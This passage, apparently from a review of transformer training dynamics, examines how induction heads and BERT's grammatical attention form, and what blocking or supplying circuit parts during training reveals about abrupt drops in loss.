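- To use a token further back, a head in the first layer has to fetch it and the second layer has to compare it. While the head outputs nothing, the second layer gains nothing by reading from it, and while the second layer does not read from it, the head gains nothing by fetching the token.

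The second reason is the same deadlock as in the linear network, where neither weight has a gradient if both are zero. This suggests that in real transformers, a head and the later head that reads from it should depend on each other.

Varre and colleagues also trained a small transformer, with two heads in the first layer and one in the second, on sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of five. At first, both first-layer heads spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens. After the loss dropped to the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. Then only one of them shifted, to the token before that, and the loss fell again.

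The proof holds for a simplified transformer with some of its weights fixed, in the limit of very long sequences and very large weights. It describes only the places where training could slow down. Varre and colleagues did not prove that training must reach them or work out how long it would stay there.

### A cliff that depends on two layers

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) analyze how training escapes such a plateau. They train a two-layer transformer on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The model first predicts from how often each state has occurred. If the training data contain enough different chains, it later switches abruptly to predicting from what followed earlier occurrences of the current state, which requires an induction circuit.

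They simplified the transformer until two numbers accounted for most of the change. δ measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, and β measures how strongly the second layer matches the current state against what the first layer has stored. Both are about zero on the plateau. In a rough calculation, the first term that lowers the loss is proportional to β × δ, so neither number helps without the other, as in the linear network.

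A more careful calculation also finds small separate terms:

loss ≈ plateau loss − c₁β − c₂δ

Both numbers can therefore start growing on their own. The separate term for δ exists mainly because the state just before the current one is slightly more likely than average to come next, so attending to it helps a little. The term for β exists because a state appears slightly more often than average in the text before the states that usually follow it. Once β and δ have both gradually grown to about 1, the nonlinearity of the softmax makes the loss fall abruptly, which Gibson and colleagues describe as a cliff.

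They checked the calculation by replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence with a random one, which removes the main reason for δ to grow on its own. As predicted, β still grew in proportion to time t, but δ now grew in proportion to t². We would expect this if δ grows at a rate proportional to β, which is itself proportional to t.

In the altered task, the first layer therefore depends on the second, the reverse of what one would expect from the finished circuit. In the two-layer language model, previous-token heads developed first. The two results are compatible because ordinary text gives previous-token heads another use, predicting common phrases, and because a weight such as β can grow long before it visibly affects the network's behavior.

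Parts can also hold one another back. With fewer than about 94 different chains, the network memorizes them instead of forming an induction circuit. Gibson and colleagues explain this as a competition in which the circuit that predicts better early on gains more influence over the output, which reduces the gradient reaching the other. Near the threshold, some of 64 runs formed the induction circuit quickly, while others had not after 50,000 iterations. A small early lead by one circuit may therefore cause a network-wide switch of strategy.

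The theory of the cliff assumes an unlimited number of chains and plain gradient descent. Its prediction for how the transition time grows with sequence length also held in a more standard transformer. But Gibson and colleagues found that other training algorithms and ways of encoding position introduce effects the theory does not capture.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that nobody has fully established the link between head specialization and saddle-to-saddle dynamics in realistic transformers. It also describes experiments where many heads develop induction-like behavior gradually and their contributions are largely additive, even though the overall transition is sharp. A theory based on multiplication gives no reason for two induction heads in the same layer to change together, because each can lower the loss without the other. It does give a reason for an induction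 head to change together with the previous-token head it reads from, so blocking one head in this pair should have the clearest effect on the other.

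## What happens to a stage when one of its parts is blocked?

In theory, an induction head and the previous-token head it reads from should depend on each other, but we can't tell whether they do from when they form. If the previous-token head forms first in every run, the induction head may need it, or the induction head may just take longer to learn, as a weak mode in a linear network takes longer than a strong one.

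To tell whether a stage is one reorganization or many local changes, researchers have to change one component during training and watch another. They can block a component so that it never develops. They can also supply it in finished form from the start, which should make any component that depends on it form sooner.

Removing a component from a finished network takes less computation than blocking it during training, but it tests only whether the network uses the component now, and the result can mislead. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a component may be a leftover from earlier in training, like the human tailbone, and still be so entangled with other components that removing it does damage. Removal at the end can also miss components that the network once depended on. As an example, Chen and colleagues cite work by Ranadive and colleagues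 on neurons that respond mainly to one class of input, which networks need only early in training.

A researcher who blocks only the heads that score as induction heads may also leave part of the circuit in place. Xu turned off groups of heads in billion-parameter models, both when the induction circuit formed and at the end of training. Some heads had stopped attending the way induction heads do, but the model still needed them to repeat sequences, because they had become duplicate-token heads. The model also needed one head that had never looked like an induction head.

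### The step in the loss curve

The best-known candidate for a single reorganization is the phase change that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 after following 34 transformers through training. In those with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same window. Before this window, the loss at the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats lower than at the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes.

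The loss curve has a small bump at this point, where the loss, which had been falling more and more slowly, briefly falls faster. Olsson and colleagues found no other such bump. Because the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, they took the bump as a sign of a widespread change in the model's behavior.

A small change in a network can cause a widespread change in its behavior. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that 31.7% of the tokens in their training data completed a pair of tokens seen earlier in the same text. An induction circuit could predict these tokens. If it lowered the loss on them by 0.3 nats, the average loss would fall by about 0.1 nats, so a few heads could produce a visible step in the loss curve.

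Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They called it strong and causal for small attention-only models, where they could remove each head in turn, and medium and causal for small models that also have multilayer perceptrons. For large models, they called it medium and only correlational because they had no ablations.

The experiment in which they gave every head direct access to the previous token amounts to supplying part of the circuit. An attention head compares the current token with a "key" at each earlier position, and they let every head mix each key with the one before it:

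k′ⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the usual key at position j, and σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. If it is 0, the head compares the current token with whatever came just before each earlier position, as an induction head needs to. The change made in-context learning appear earlier, which supports a dependence between the two types of head. But it does not show that everything else in the window depends on induction heads, since every head could use the extra information. Olsson and colleagues considered this evidence weak for large models.

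### Supplying the parts of the induction circuit

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the parts of the circuit separately in a transformer small enough to train on a laptop in about seven minutes. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character from the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the third character's label. Labels were assigned at random in each sequence, so the network could solve the task only by finding the matching character and copying its label.

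The network had two attention layers with eight heads each. It first learned that the answer is one of the two labels in the sequence, which gives 50% accuracy and a loss of about 0.69 nats. After a plateau, the loss fell abruptly and accuracy reached 99.99% as induction heads formed in the second layer.

Singh and colleagues then replaced selected activations with ideal values throughout training, which they call clamping. For example, they made a first-layer head always attend to the previous token while the rest of the network trained normally. They divided the circuit into three parts:

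- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- Matching compares the third character with this information to find the right label.
- Copying passes that label to the output.

They ran these tests on the circuit that contains the strongest induction head, and supplied different parts of it.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three parts | Plateau, then a drop that takes about 200,000 iterations |
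| Only the attention of a previous-token head | Everything else | Much the same |
| First layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop (about 75,000 iterations) |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a quick drop (about 50,000 iterations) |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

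The loss still dropped abruptly as long as at least two parts had to develop together. When only one part was left to develop, the loss fell more or less smoothly from the beginning.

Singh and colleagues explain this with a model that multiplies three vectors. With single numbers instead of vectors, the model behaves like one mode in a three-layer linear network. If all three numbers start at 0.1, their product reaches half its final value at time 9.1. If one of them has its final value of 1 from the start, the product gets there at time 2.3. If two do, it gets there at time 0.6, and there is no plateau because the third number grows fastest at the beginning. An abrupt change in the whole can therefore come from parts that would each develop smoothly if the others were already there.

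Copying developed smoothly only when Singh and colleagues gave the network perfect matching throughout training. They also took an ordinary training run, gave the network perfect matching at each checkpoint, and measured the loss. In that test copying seemed to develop abruptly, because in an ordinary run its development is tied to that of the other parts. Comparing checkpoints would therefore have missed the smooth development.

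The data can delay the drop in loss by making any one part harder to learn. More classes of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, and more labels slowed the learning of copying but not matching. Both changes made the loss drop later.

Supplying a part was difficult. Singh and colleagues first tried copying the first layer's weights from a finished network into a new one. The new network learned much faster if the finished one had started from the same random weights. A first layer can store the same information in many different directions of the residual stream, so it helps only if the second layer reads from the directions it uses. This dependence between the layers modestly supports viewing the circuit as a whole structure.

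### Do several induction heads need one another?

All eight heads in the second layer came to behave somewhat like induction heads, head 3 first and most strongly. The finished network reached 98% accuracy with head 3 alone, and also with only the other seven. Removing any single head other than head 3 had almost no effect. The heads' outputs add together and are largely redundant.

Singh and colleagues then trained the network with only one second-layer head active from the start. The network learned the task whichever head they chose, though later than with all eight active. So each induction head can form without the others, but together they speed up learning.

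The heads still affect one another's timing. Head 1 was the second to form in the full network, but the third slowest when trained alone. Singh and colleagues considered whether later heads form to correct the mistakes of earlier ones, and found mixed evidence. Head 3 alone got 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences wrong. If the other heads had formed to fix these mistakes, they should do better on those sequences than on the full set. Head 5, for instance, did worse, getting 56% of them right and 65% overall. But head 3 was relatively poor at copying two of the five labels, and heads 1 and 5 copied those two almost perfectly.

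The network also had three previous-token heads, which didn't pair off with the induction heads. One of them could supply three different induction heads, and the strongest induction head could use any of the three previous-token heads. The two-layer language model had equal numbers of previous-token heads and induction heads in all four of its runs, but this result is a reason not to take the equal numbers as a sign that the heads develop in pairs.

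These experiments support the view that the parts of the circuit depend on one another, so the circuit is a small unit. They do not support treating all the induction heads as one unit. The induction heads in the language model form at different times, as one would expect if each can form without the others.

The main results held across five sets of starting weights. But Singh and colleagues trained the network on only one task, which one circuit can solve, so it had no other abilities that could have changed at the same time.

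*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) summarizes another transformer's weights in 19 numbers, three of which together make up an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change during training, the induction head emerged just as before, or slightly faster. This is good evidence that the parts of the circuit change together without needing changes in the rest of the network, at least on a task this simple.

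### Blocking grammatical attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues blocked what they call syntactic attention structure, which is much broader than one circuit. They trained BERT, a 12-layer transformer that learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. Some of its heads come to focus on grammatical neighbors, and this is the structure they blocked. For example, when the model has to predict "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head may attend to the adjective and another to the verb.

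The measurement uses the attention head that best identifies each grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. The head's prediction for a given word is the other word with the strongest attention to or from it, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

BERT's loss fell steeply between steps 20,000 and 30,000, and two changes happened during this drop. The attention score spiked first. Then accuracy rose on BLiMP, which tests whether the model prefers a grammatical sentence like "These patients do respect themselves" to an ungrammatical one like "These patients do respect himself".

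This order suggests that grammatical ability depends on the attention structure. But when Chen and colleagues compared 25 finished BERT models that differed in their random seeds, models with a higher attention score were no better at grammar and had no lower loss. Observation alone therefore gave no clear answer, so they changed the training objective:

loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ γ(x, y)

The sum runs over all pairs of grammatically connected words x and y. The term γ is the strongest attention between the two words, in both directions, from any head in any layer. A positive λ penalizes this attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The researchers trained the models further on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

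| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Penalized throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Penalized for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

When Chen and colleagues applied the penalty throughout training, neither the spike in attention nor the later rise in grammatical accuracy clearly appeared. In the other runs, the rise in accuracy always followed the start of the spike, even when they moved the spike to a different time. This is strong evidence that the rise depends on the spike. But rewarding the attention structure did not improve grammar beyond the normal level, so the structure seems to be necessary but not sufficient.

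The suppressed model's loss dropped at about step 6,000, earlier than in normal training. Chen and colleagues think the model was learning to use words from further away, regardless of grammar, because it first improved at predicting words from long stretches of text, and its attention depended less on how close a word was.

This alternative strategy competes with the grammatical one. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty after 3,000 steps, grammatical attention formed sooner and more strongly than in normal training, though the benefit to the model faded in longer runs. When they removed it well after the alternative had appeared, grammatical attention never spiked. Removing it while the alternative was forming produced the worst models on every measure.

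Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the prediction for a whole structure, that blocking one part makes the change fail or take another form everywhere. The change did take another form, and it affected most of the tests. But Chen and colleagues penalized every head in every layer, so they did not test how blocking one part affects the rest. They also did not track when each head specialized, so the heads for different grammatical relations may form a single organization, or they may form separately and all contribute to the same score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may act on something closely related to grammatical attention instead of the attention itself.

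#### One big breakthrough or many small ones?

In an appendix, Chen and colleagues ask whether BERT's drop in loss is one breakthrough or many small ones. They took short segments of different lengths from 1,000 documents, hid one token in each, and measured the probability the model gave the right token. In the normal model, predictions improved at every segment length at once, when grammatical attention appeared. In the model where that attention was suppressed, they improved one length after another, from the longest to the shortest, while the overall loss fell smoothly.

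Blocking one structure appeared to split a joint change into a series of separate ones, which would suggest that the structure had linked the changes. But the normal model made its gains later in training, when Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints less often. They warn that this alone may explain why the gains seem simultaneous, since the gains could have come one after another between two checkpoints. They could settle this by repeating the normal run with more frequent checkpoints.

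### Changing what the data reward

Researchers can also block a circuit without editing the network, by changing the loss so that the circuit no longer helps reduce it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) did this in a language model with 3 million parameters, using susceptibilities to decide which tokens to weight more or less in the loss. Giving the relevant tokens less weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while giving them more weight made the heads form sooner and more strongly. Normally trained models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, but models trained with the most extra weight often had three.

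In this experiment the data are a common outside cause that changes several induction heads together. The result also suggests why only some runs of the two-layer language model developed a second induction head. The pressure to learn induction from ordinary text may be close to the minimum needed to form one.

The heads need not respond equally. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) changed the training data of a 14-million-parameter model, which strengthened or weakened its main induction head. The other induction heads also grew stronger or weaker, some much less than others, and all kept their function. Other types of head remained distinct. So the common driver affected a family of similar heads without reorganizing the rest of the network.

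Şahin and colleagues used the same approach to test whether other abilities depend on the induction phase change. They trained two models, with a billion parameters each, on the same text. They trained one normally. For the other, they left out the loss on every token that induction could predict, so copying did not lower its training loss.

Leaving these tokens out of the training signal blocked most of the circuit. At step 5,000, the normal model repeated random sequences with 93.7% accuracy and the altered model with 13.3%. A third model, trained with equally many randomly chosen tokens left out, reached 93.5%, so the smaller amount of training signal did not cause the altered model's low accuracy. In the normal model, 12 of the 128 heads scored above 80% for attending like induction heads, and most reached that score abruptly. Only one head did so in the altered model, and its score rose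 gradually.

Olsson and colleagues suggested that the phase change might be the source of most in-context learning. If so, blocking it should also harm tasks that require working out a rule from examples. Şahin and colleagues tested 34 tasks that copying cannot solve, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". The altered model learned these at about the same time as the normal one and averaged 19.5% at the end of training, compared with 20.6% for the normal model. When none of the examples in the prompt had the same answer as the question, the altered model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%.

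Function-vector heads, the heads that matter most for such tasks, also developed in the altered model. Earlier research had suggested that induction heads turn into function-vector heads later in training. This experiment shows that function-vector heads can form without a normal set of induction heads.

Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the in-context learning score, the measure behind the original phase change, using only tokens that copying cannot predict. The sudden improvement disappeared even in the normal model, so the improvement that Olsson and colleagues observed came mostly from copying. The more abstract kind of in-context learning does not seem to be part of the same phase change. If the two appear at about the same time, coincidence is a better explanation than dependence.

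The experiment has several limitations. The main comparison used one random seed, and two further seeds ran with different hardware and numerical precision. Accuracy was low on many tasks for both models, which makes a difference harder to see. The model with randomly chosen omissions trained for only 5,000 of the 19,900 steps. The altered model still had some heads that attended like induction heads, although six of the ten with the highest scores made the repeated token less likely.

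Şahin and colleagues think that these heads may have survived because previous-token heads are useful for other purposes, such as combining the fragments of a word. They tested part of this idea by taking the output of layer 4 from step 5,000 of the normal run, which contains information about previous tokens, and inserting it into an untrained copy of the model. The highest induction score among the later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most were also among the top five in the finished model. Previous-token information can therefore start a weak form of induction in heads whose random starting weights happen to suit it, but these heads need training to become working induction heads.
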